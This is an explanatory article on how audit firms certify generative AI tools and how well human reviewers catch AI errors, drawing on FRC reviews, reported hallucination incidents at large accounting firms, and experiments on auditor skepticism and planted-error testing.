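Certification usually began with a business case. Methods specialists checked that the tool suited the firm's audit methods, and testers compared its output with the expected answers or reviewed its code. The tool's owner, the methods specialists and the audit business typically approved it. Firms often ran a pilot before full release, sometimes on lower-risk audits. Some UK firms recertified tools that their global network had already approved, while others did no further testing.

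Audit teams could also build a tool, usually a data analysis routine, for a single client. Most firms then required the team to record in the audit file why the tool was reliable and suitable, but some of the forms did not make clear whether teams had to complete them.

Only two of the six firms explicitly listed a tool's limitations in their certification templates. The others said they covered limitations in training and guidance. The limitations may be the most valuable part of the certificate for a reviewer. If she reads that a tool "does not read amendments reliably", for example, she knows which contracts to open. She learns almost nothing from the approval alone, and she won't find the evidence behind it in the audit file because it stays with the central team.

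When the FRC asked, the firms were using generative AI for tools such as chatbots, and they acknowledged that their certification processes might not cover the additional risks of AI. The FRC urged them to make the necessary changes as soon as possible. A year later, its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reported that some firms were using generative AI to perform audit procedures and write documentation, though inspectors had seen only limited use. The FRC plans another thematic review, on how the largest firms control these tools. Until it publishes the results, the best public account of certification predates most of the agents that firms are now rolling out.

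### When the model changes

Most of the six firms recertified a tool only when it changed, and they generally relied on the tool's owner to notice the change. Two firms asked owners to confirm each year whether there had been significant changes or problems. One firm recertified every tool at least once every three years.

This is reasonable for ordinary software, because the owner usually helps approve each change. It is riskier for a tool built on another company's language model. The supplier may update the model without anyone at the audit firm changing the tool, unless the firm has fixed the version it uses. KPMG draws on technology from Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft and OpenAI, and EY builds its agents on Microsoft's systems.

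Audit teams may not notice changes to their AI tools either. Mackenzie considers it an advantage that KPMG can add capabilities "below the end-user layer", where staff benefit from them at once. A senior could therefore review contracts in January with a different tool from the one her firm tested in November. According to Alkan, EY monitors its agents for "model drift", a gradual change in a model's behavior.

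A firm can test an update by running the old and new versions of the tool on the same documents and reading every case where they disagree. Suppose the old version misread ten of 500 test contracts and the new one misreads five different ones. Accuracy has risen from 98% to 99%, but if the five new errors are all missed rights of return, the update has made the tool more dangerous for an audit of revenue. The two versions disagree on only 15 contracts, which an accountant could read in an afternoon.

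None of the six firms formally measured how its tools affected audit quality. They mainly counted how many teams used popular tools, typically to manage software licenses, and one reported usage against targets. A usage target could do harm, because a team that stops using an unreliable tool lowers the usage figures. When Zaki asked how KPMG measures success, Mackenzie put audit quality first but did not offer a measure of it. A firm could start by counting the errors that reviewers correct and the errors found only after the audit opinion is issued.

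An outside certificate would not fill this gap. CFO Dive reported that a KPMG agent had passed AIUC-1, an external standard for AI agents, but the agent interviews staff to collect their expertise and is not an audit tool. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG said the certificate was evidence of rigor but did not eliminate the risks.

### Errors that nobody looked up

The best-known failure to review AI output at a large accounting firm happened in consulting work rather than an audit. In 2025, Deloitte Australia wrote a report for the federal employment department about a system that automatically penalizes jobseekers. The report cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of generative AI and agreed to repay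 the last installment of a fee of about A$440,000. The firm said the corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations.

KPMG withdrew a report on customer experience in 2026 after an outside check found apparent AI errors. In the report, 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority, but the figure was 71% in KPMG's own survey from the same month, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. EY had withdrawn a report on loyalty programs a month earlier over apparently fabricated footnotes, People Matters reported.

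These errors were unusually easy to catch. A reviewer can search for a book title in a minute, and KPMG staff could have checked the firm's own survey. A return clause missing from a table is much harder to spot because there is no suspicious reference to look up. Audits do, however, have safeguards that these reports may have lacked, including workpapers, engagement quality reviews and the prospect of inspection. The three cases can't show how often AI errors get into audits, but they make it harder to assume that someone at a large firm must have checked the source.

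### Lower fees and fewer hours

Christina Ho of Oath CPAs, a former PCAOB board member, tells finance chiefs to ask auditors who advertise their AI, "When is my fee coming down?" Oath competes with traditional firms by selling "machine checking machine" audits that cost 25% less than theirs. Its software connects directly to clients' accounting and banking systems, The Daily Upside reports.

Oath works after each monthly or quarterly close instead of concentrating its work around the year-end, which could greatly reduce reviewers' workload in the busy season. If the 8,352 flagged items in the invented audit arrived evenly through the year, investigating them would take about 116 hours a month, instead of nearly 1,400 hours in the busy season. The auditor could also find February's wrong price file in March. KPMG says it is moving supervision earlier too.

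Using one AI tool to check another is less reassuring, since both may miss the same clause. Automation bias is one of Ho's main worries, and she suggests that clients ask, "How do you know the AI output is correct?", which Oath's clients should ask as well.

A firm can charge a lower fee without cutting review. Suppose the invented audit used to take 3,000 hours of preparation at $100 an hour and 1,000 hours of review at $200, which comes to $500,000. The table shows how many hours of review the firm can afford as AI reduces preparation, both at the old fee and at one 25% lower. The example assumes that the fee only has to cover these hours and that the software is free.

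| Preparation time saved | Review hours at $500,000 | Review hours at $375,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,450 | 825 |
| 50% | 1,750 | 1,125 |
| 70% | 2,050 | 1,425 |

The firm must save about 42% of the preparation time to offer the discount and keep its 1,000 hours of review. If it promises the discount first and the tool saves only 30%, the reviewers lose 175 hours. They may also need more time than before, since they can't judge an agent by how carefully it worked last year.

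If fees stay the same as AI saves time, a firm has plenty of money for extra review, but it could also keep the savings as profit. KPMG told the Financial Times that AI offers "clear time-saving opportunities" but did not say whether fees would fall. Paul Goodhew, EY's global assurance innovation leader, told Alkan that he expects pricing to move away from hourly rates, toward factors including risk, complexity, value and technology. This makes sense if software does more of the work, but when the price doesn't depend on hours, every hour of review that a firm cuts adds to its profit.

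Firms may also offer clients more "insights" instead of a discount. The FRC warned in November 2026 that sharing AI-generated insights with audit clients could threaten auditors' independence, particularly if the work that produced them falls outside the audit.

Audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's auditor, could push for more review as well as lower fees. PCAOB staff interviewed more than 250 committee chairs in 2025, and the discussions of AI covered its possible effect on fees, according to Mondaq. In a UK report described by Business Standard, 23% of chairs had "limited" confidence in the use of AI in their companies' audits, and their concerns included auditors relying on it too much. A chair offered a cheaper audit could ask how many hours of senior and partner time it includes and compare that with last year's audit.

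The FRC's 2026 figures for UK firms show sustained workload pressure and high turnover among the experienced staff who would review AI output. An AI tool can take over invoice matching from junior staff fairly quickly, but it takes years to replace a manager who can recognise a suspicious invoice.

### Reviewing work they have never done

Junior auditors used to learn by doing reconciliations and reading documents. Marc Welters of Norea, the Dutch organization for IT auditors, told Alkan that AI is taking over these tasks first, so juniors will increasingly judge a machine's findings instead of performing the procedures themselves. Mackenzie expects technology to speed up new auditors' learning and so shorten their apprenticeship. That may be true of learning to use the tools, but a junior who has never read a distributor contract from start to finish may not think to look for the right of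 return in an amendment.

The firms are spending heavily on training. KPMG brought nearly 1,000 US interns to its training center in 2026 to practice critical thinking, skepticism and evaluating AI-assisted work. EY says it has built a program to train all its audit and technology risk staff this year. PwC Australia trains its auditors to direct AI agents and requires new audit staff to attend a digital academy that covers generative AI, according to its *How we’re upskilling our people for the future of audit*.

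PwC's US auditors average more than 90 hours of training a year, and the firm counted over 50,000 hours of AI training in its 2025 financial year. If the practice had 10,000 auditors, that AI training would come to about five hours each. That is probably enough time to learn to operate a tool and hear a warning about its mistakes, but too little to practice finding those mistakes in real contracts.

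Some firms want the software to do part of the teaching. Deloitte's agents have a "tutor mode" that offers short lessons during the work, and Oath's product can prompt employees to check particular items. Prompts help with known problems, but they help less when the tool misses something and fails to detect the omission. A tutor built on the same model may also give a confident-sounding explanation of the wrong result.

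Oath gives people with about two years' experience direct contact with clients, while others review their work. That may partly make up for what they no longer learn from paperwork, since a junior can learn a lot about how distributors return goods by talking to a sales manager. The FRC reports that some UK firms have also started to put more weight on curiosity when they hire.

Firms may have fewer juniors to train. KPMG and PwC both cut their graduate recruitment sharply in 2025, according to ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*. The cuts save money now, but today's graduates will be managers in the early 2030s, so a firm that hires fewer of them will have fewer candidates to review its AI agents' work.

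A firm could keep some of the old apprenticeship without adding many hours. In the invented audit, a new junior could spend about ten hours reading the 40 distributor contracts and writing down their terms before seeing the tool's table. She would learn what a right of return looks like, and the senior would get an independent check on the riskiest contracts. But the firm would have to budget for those ten hours even though the tool had already processed the contracts.

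## Do auditors catch AI errors, and what makes them check harder?

Whether ten hours for the distributor contracts is justified depends on how many of the tool's errors reviewers would otherwise miss. Almost nobody has measured this. As of late 2026, there seems to be no published experiment in which practicing auditors reviewed generative AI output containing known errors and researchers counted how many the auditors found.

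In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments in which auditors either complete a loan-loss task themselves or have generative AI complete it. They expect auditors who use AI to be less motivated and to show worse judgment on the next task, so a firm that looked only at the automated task would miss this decline. Because AI can complete the loan-loss task without help, the experiments won't show how often auditors catch its mistakes.

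### Finance managers with planted errors

The closest evidence comes from company managers. For a preliminary paper, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 managers five documents with planted errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and human resources managers reviewed job descriptions. The researchers told one group that an AI tool had drafted the documents, another that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had, and a third that a human employee called Alex had. The documents were the same in all three groups.

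Managers who thought they were checking an AI tool's work caught about 41% of the errors. About 30% of the things they marked as errors were not errors.

The managers did no better when they thought a person had written the documents. The results rule out an average difference of more than about four percentage points in either direction. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that people check each other's work carefully but accept a machine's work with little checking. However, nearly a quarter of the managers in the two groups being compared could not correctly say afterwards who had drafted the documents, which weakens the test.

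The label did seem to matter at companies that already list AI agents on their organization charts, which employed 23% of the managers surveyed. There the catch rate fell from 37% for an "AI tool" to about 30% for an "AI employee". The share of responsibility that managers assigned themselves fell from 51% to about 42%, and they assigned most of the difference to the software.

*Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) presents this to business readers as an 18% drop in errors found. The published summary omits that the drop occurred only at companies with AI on the organization chart. The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) reports both results. The subgroup probably had only 50 or 60 managers per label, and the public part of the trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026),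 does not mention this comparison. The subgroup result should be tested in a second experiment before anyone relies on it, though calling software a tool in the meantime has no downside for a firm.

In the comparison group, 98% asked for another reviewer when it was free, but only 45% did when it could cost them money. These less publicized results matter more for auditors, because an audit senior always has a manager above her and doesn't have to pay for the extra review.

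The researchers also paid managers who asked for help after catching fewer than half of the errors, and penalized those who asked after catching most of them. Only 58% of the comparison group made the right choice, little better than guessing. A senior who feels she has read the contracts carefully may therefore misjudge how many errors she missed.

Audit seniors have more training in checking documents than most managers, and they sign off on the result. But 20 minutes for five documents is four minutes each, the same time the senior in the invented audit had for each of her 59 contracts.

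### Warnings that auditors ignored

Researchers have tested the related question of whether auditors follow up when software finds something odd. In *Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, Li, Brazel and colleagues showed auditors an analysis of a company's sales. Most of the data agreed with the company's other figures and with industry trends, but one part did not, which raised the possibility of fraud.

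AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports results for 173 practitioners. Among those whose scenario said they had developed the analysis themselves, 54% wanted more work done and went to their supervisor or the company's management. Only 26% did so when they had inherited the same analysis from someone else, and 34% did so when the inherited analysis came with a detailed memo on how its developer had built it.

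The researchers attribute the gap to psychological ownership, meaning that people care less about a test that does not feel like their own. Nearly every AI tool in a large firm is inherited, because a central team builds it and gives the finished tool to the audit senior.

The memo is a low-cost remedy, and NC State University (2025) quotes Brazel describing its result as "substantially better", which seems generous. If the three groups were the same size, the difference between 26% and 34% is about five people, and a gap that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. The gap between 26% and 54% is much too large to attribute to chance. Even the better figure may overstate how well the auditors did, since it includes people who asked management for an explanation, and management might be the source of the fraud.

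Frequent false alarms also lower auditors' skepticism. *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions* (Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues, 2020) found this in an experiment with practicing auditors that varied how often a tool's red flags turned out to be nothing. This is a sensible reaction to a bad tool, up to a point. If only one flag in 23 is a real error, as in the invented audit, a junior who has cleared 22 in a row has learned to expect innocent explanations.

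### Too little trust and too much

The best-known experiment on auditors and AI found that auditors trusted AI too little. In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford, Dennis and colleagues asked auditors to judge a bank's allowance for loan losses, the amount it sets aside for loans that borrowers may not repay. An early draft, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the details.

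The participants were 170 seniors from Big Four firms. They read evidence from their imaginary firm suggesting that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million, partly because management had used only the two most favorable of three property price indices. The evidence was identical for everyone, but some seniors read that it came from the firm's valuation specialists and others that it came from the firm's AI system. The researchers told both groups that the firm approved of the source. The seniors then proposed an adjustment to the bank's figures.

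| How management made its estimate | Average adjustment, evidence from human specialists | Average adjustment, evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Market data applied in a uniform way | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Judgment of loan officers and analysts | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

When management's method looked systematic, audit seniors who received the AI evidence proposed adjustments little more than half as large as those who received the human evidence. When management had plainly relied on judgment, it made no clear difference whether the evidence came from AI or a human. A systematic method can be just as biased, because choosing a favorable index shifts the estimate for every loan.

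The result is somewhat fragile. The draft leaves out 29 people who misremembered a key detail of the case, and the difference between the two rows is no longer statistically significant when they are included. Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit. Today's seniors may trust it more because they have used it daily.

Some auditors may discount AI because it makes their skills look dated. In experiments described by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), highly experienced auditors ranked analytical thinking among their strongest skills and data analytics and IT among their weakest. According to Gies College of Business (2026), the researchers examined whether auditors would accept AI-supported advice more readily after writing briefly about what they do best. Firms should be careful with such exercises, because one that makes auditors more open to good advice from AI could also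 make them more open to bad advice.

There is less direct evidence that auditors trust AI too much. The closest comes from a study of bookkeeping, Choi and Xie's *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), in which accountants used software that classified transactions and showed a confidence score for each. Stanford GSB reports that senior accountants stepped in when the score was low, while junior staff were more likely to accept the answer even then. CFO Dive quotes the researchers as saying that less experienced accountants may also underuse the AI's suggestions. Inexperience could plausibly cause both mistakes, because someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one will accept some bad ones and reject some good ones.

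Both findings can hold for auditors too, because the AI played a different role in each case. In the bank experiment, the AI contradicted the client, and a senior who believed it had to propose a large adjustment that management did not want, so doubting it was easier. When a table of 4,000 contracts shows "none" in every row, believing the AI is easier, because doubting it means hours of reading. An auditor who ignores the one odd part of the inherited sales analysis doubts the tool's warning but believes the rest of its results.

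If this explanation is right, too little trust in AI and too much usually do the same damage, because both leave the client's figures unchanged. Nobody seems to have tested this properly, but researchers could do so by giving auditors two versions of the same AI output, one supporting management's number and one disputing it, with errors planted in both.

It would also help to know how hard the auditors were thinking. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, argue that auditors use the source of evidence as a mental shortcut, particularly when they are not considering the evidence itself in depth. Gies College of Business (2025) describes research by Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford in which the way a firm described an AI's ability to adapt influenced how far people relied on its estimates. A tired senior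 in February may also rely on a workpaper's fluent writing or head office's approval instead of examining the evidence closely.

### Better work, but no count of missed errors

AI could improve audits overall even if reviewers miss many of its mistakes. Choi and Xie's field data come from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used one company's accounting software. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Early evidence on human + Ai in accounting* (2025), accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week. They also moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as talking to clients and checking quality, and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner.

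The abstract also reports better financial reporting, with ledgers 12% more detailed. Extra detail, such as splitting travel costs into flights, hotels and meals, makes a ledger more useful only if the entries are in the right categories. The firms also chose to adopt AI, and better-run firms may have done so sooner. To deal with this, Choi and Xie planned an experiment with about 300 accountants that would measure errors as well as speed. Its results would apply only partly to auditors, because a bookkeeper records a client's transactions and has no reason to suspect that the client invented them.

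*Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?* (Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues, 2022) used employees' resumes to count the AI specialists at each audit firm, as a measure of the firm's investment in AI. Holmstrom and Peters summarize the result as better audits and lower fees, with some loss of auditors' jobs. This is encouraging and covers real audits, but research of this kind usually judges quality by restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. An audit that misses an error therefore counts as a success if nobody discovers the error. The AI was also of an older type than the models that now write workpapers.

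CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* describes another experiment, in which novice auditors with generative AI identified more relevant fraud risks than experienced auditors without it, and experienced auditors with AI did best. Listing risks suits a language model because an auditor can dismiss a bad suggestion in a few seconds, and a good one may be a risk she would have missed. Errors matter more in a table of contract terms, because each wrong entry goes into the evidence.

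### Planting errors

A firm could plant errors to find out how many its reviewers catch. Airport security services do this by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. The experiment with ALEX-3 used planted errors only to measure how well managers checked. Planting errors may also improve checking, because a reviewer who knows that the table contains errors has a reason to look for them and can learn afterwards what she missed. No experiment described here has tested this on auditors.

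Suppose the firm changes 40 entries in a copy of the AI tool's contract table, for example by replacing "12 months" with "none". The senior checks the altered rows, mixed in with unaltered ones, against the contracts. She finds 20 of the 40 changes, so her probability of detecting one is about one half.

That estimate is rough because it rests on only 40 planted errors. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 66%. Finding 50 out of 100 would narrow the interval to 40% to 60%, and narrowing it to five points either way would take nearly 400 planted errors. The rough estimate is still useful for adjusting the 2% limit from a clean random sample of 149 contracts, which rises to 4%, or to nearly 6% at the bottom of the interval.

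The average can also hide poor detection of the errors that matter. Suppose 20 of the planted errors were wrong prices, of which she found 17 (85%), and the other 20 were missing rights of return, of which she found three (15%). For rights of return, her clean sample of 149 can't support a limit lower than about 13%. A firm that reported only the 50% average would miss this.

The same method can estimate how many real errors she missed. If she found three real errors alongside the 20 planted ones, and her detection probability was one half, the estimate is that the rows contained about six real errors and about three are still there. With so few real errors, this estimate is little better than a guess, and it assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

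Real AI errors are probably harder to catch than planted ones. A test with planted errors leaves out mistakes that nobody at the firm has thought of. A clumsily planted error may clash with another column in the same row, which would make it easier to spot than a real misreading that fits the rest of the row. Reviewers may also know they are being tested and check more carefully.

Planted errors are also more common than real ones. If the firm put all 40 into the 219 contracts that the senior was going to read in full, nearly one in five contracts would contain a planted error, while perhaps one in 50 would contain a mistake by the tool. People in laboratory searches tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so the senior may miss a larger share of the tool's mistakes than of the planted errors. A firm could reduce this problem by planting two errors in each of 20 audits, but it would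 then learn how likely 20 seniors are, on average, to catch an error and very little about any one of them. It could make the errors more realistic by reusing mistakes that its tools have made and reviewers have reported.

Planting errors takes fairly little time. If a convincing error takes 15 minutes to write, 40 of them take ten hours, and a large firm can reuse them. The bigger danger is that a planted error stays in the table. A central team has to keep a list of the errors and restore all 40 original entries before anyone relies on the table, or the firm will have falsified its own evidence. Some staff will resent the test, particularly if the results appear in their annual reviews.

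### Reading the contract first

Noting a contract's terms before looking at the tool's row, as in the review of the 4,000 contracts, is a form of independent re-performance. Li and colleagues' result gives this practice some indirect support, because a reviewer who has written her own notes may feel that the question is her own and follow up when the tool's output differs from them. But none of the experiments above compared auditors who read the document first with auditors who started from the output. The practice is borrowed from fields such as breast screening, where two radiologists often read the same images separately.

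Writing a note before looking at the tool's output adds perhaps two minutes per contract, or about seven hours for 219 contracts. More importantly, the tool saves no reading time on those contracts, so a firm can realistically do this only for the riskiest ones and a sample of the rest.

Independent reading also lets a firm estimate detection probability from real errors. Suppose juniors and seniors on many audits read the same contracts without seeing each other's notes. The juniors find 60 errors and the seniors find 50, with 30 errors found by both. The seniors therefore caught half of the errors the juniors found. If half is their usual rate, the 50 they found are half of a total of about 100. Juniors and seniors together found 80, so both groups missed about 20.

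This method doesn't require invented errors, but its estimate is still too favorable if some errors are hard for everyone to spot. If no auditor at the firm recognizes a certain return clause, it will never appear on either list, and the calculation will leave it out. One audit would also produce too few errors for a useful estimate, since at an error rate of 2%, the 219 contracts would contain four or five.

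### Written reasons for accepting an answer

A firm could instead require the reviewer to write down why she accepts the tool's answer. Wiles and colleagues cite psychological research in which people examine evidence more carefully when they expect others to evaluate their judgments. That research covers people in general, and none of the studies here tests whether writing down reasons makes auditors review AI output more carefully.

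The requirement could fail in several ways. A reviewer can write "Agreed to contract" in three seconds, and the phrase fits every row. A reviewer can also ask a language model for a reason, and the model will produce a persuasive one for a wrong answer as readily as for a right one. Someone who has to defend an answer may even become more attached to it.

A better version would ask what she saw that could have proved the tool wrong, such as a clause on returns or an amendment. At two minutes a row, this takes about as long as writing notes first, and the notes are more useful because she writes them before seeing the tool's answer. Written reasons make more sense where she can't redo the work herself, as with an AI estimate of a bank's loan losses. There, the firm could require a reason for rejecting the tool's figure as well as for accepting it. The seniors in the bank experiment might have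 found it harder to cut $28 million to $11.2 million if they had needed to explain the difference.

### Rewarding doubts that come to nothing

Researchers have tried this remedy on auditors, with mixed results. Supervisors tend to mark down staff whose justified suspicions turn out to be wrong. Brazel, Maksymov and Schaefer (2019) replicated this finding in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, but their attempt to reduce the effect failed.

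Barr-Pulliam and colleagues had more success with the auditors themselves. Consistent rewards for skepticism made them significantly more skeptical about the red flags a tool raised. But the rewards did not help when firms need them most, which is when false alarms are frequent and further investigation is less likely to find a misstatement.

So a firm would probably have to improve the tool before paying people to take it seriously. Planting errors among the flagged items might also help, since a junior who occasionally finds one has some reason to keep looking, but that combination is untested.

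The main drawback of checking flags is the time it takes. With one real error in every 23 flags and ten minutes per flag, the firm pays for almost four hours of work on false flags for each error. A manager who wants to reward that work has to justify those hours to a partner, so a bonus for juniors won't achieve much if the manager's own budget stays the same.

Outside reviewers affect these incentives too. In *Auditing with data and analytics*, Emett, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) argue that such reviewers use an "effort heuristic", judging work by how much effort it appears to have taken. According to Journal of Accountancy, the participants in their two experiments were audit partners and managers who had reviewed other teams' or firms' audits. If inspectors judge this way, a team gets more credit for opening 1,000 flags than for spending an afternoon working out which errors the software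 can't flag, even though the afternoon's work may be more useful.

Jurors may lean the other way. *The Effects of the Internal Control Opinion and Use of Audit Data* found that jurors took data analytics as a sign of a better audit and were less likely to find the auditors negligent. Neither way of judging an audit rewards a team for finding errors in its own tool.

### Confidence scores

A score next to each answer could direct the reviewer to the entries most likely to be wrong. This takes little work, because the software produces the scores and the firm only has to display them. Scores seem to help most when the reviewer already knows what to look for. The evidence for this is from Choi and Xie's bookkeepers, and PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* describes the same split between experienced accountants and beginners. A firm could therefore send low-scoring entries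 straight to a senior instead of leaving a junior to decide.

Confidence scores can also mislead a good senior. Suppose the contract tool misreads 100 of the 4,000 contracts and gives low scores to 200, including 60 of those it misread. Reading those 200 would take 50 hours and could find all 60 errors, far more than a random sample of the same size would be likely to find. The other 40 errors are among the 3,800 contracts that the tool marked as certain. If they are in the 40 distributor contracts, the scores have directed her away from the contracts she most needed to read and given her a reason to feel comfortable about skipping them.

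Before showing a tool's confidence scores to reviewers, a firm should check whether they match how often the tool is right. Of 1,000 test entries scored at 95%, about 950 should be correct. The firm should run this check separately for each column, because the scores may be accurate for prices but not for rights of return.

### A second model as checker

A second AI model could read the same contracts, and the reviewer could then check only the rows where the two models disagree. None of the studies above tested this on auditors. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem, using language models to look for errors in a company's financial statements rather than in another model's output.

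Suppose the models make unrelated mistakes and each misreads 2% of the 4,000 contracts. They would disagree on about 157, which a person could read in 39 hours. Both would be wrong on only one or two contracts, so a reviewer who settled every disagreement correctly would remove nearly all of the first tool's 80 errors.

But if both models miss the same clause, as the company's and the auditor's tools might, the 40 distributor contracts will never reach her list. A firm can test for shared mistakes by running both models on contracts with known errors, including real errors from past audits, and counting how many both miss. A second model could also make people check less. In the experiment with ALEX-3, the managers who caught fewer errors under the "AI employee" label also asked for another review more often, even when asking could cost them money. Wiles and colleagues warn that extra review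 should add to careful checking rather than replace it.
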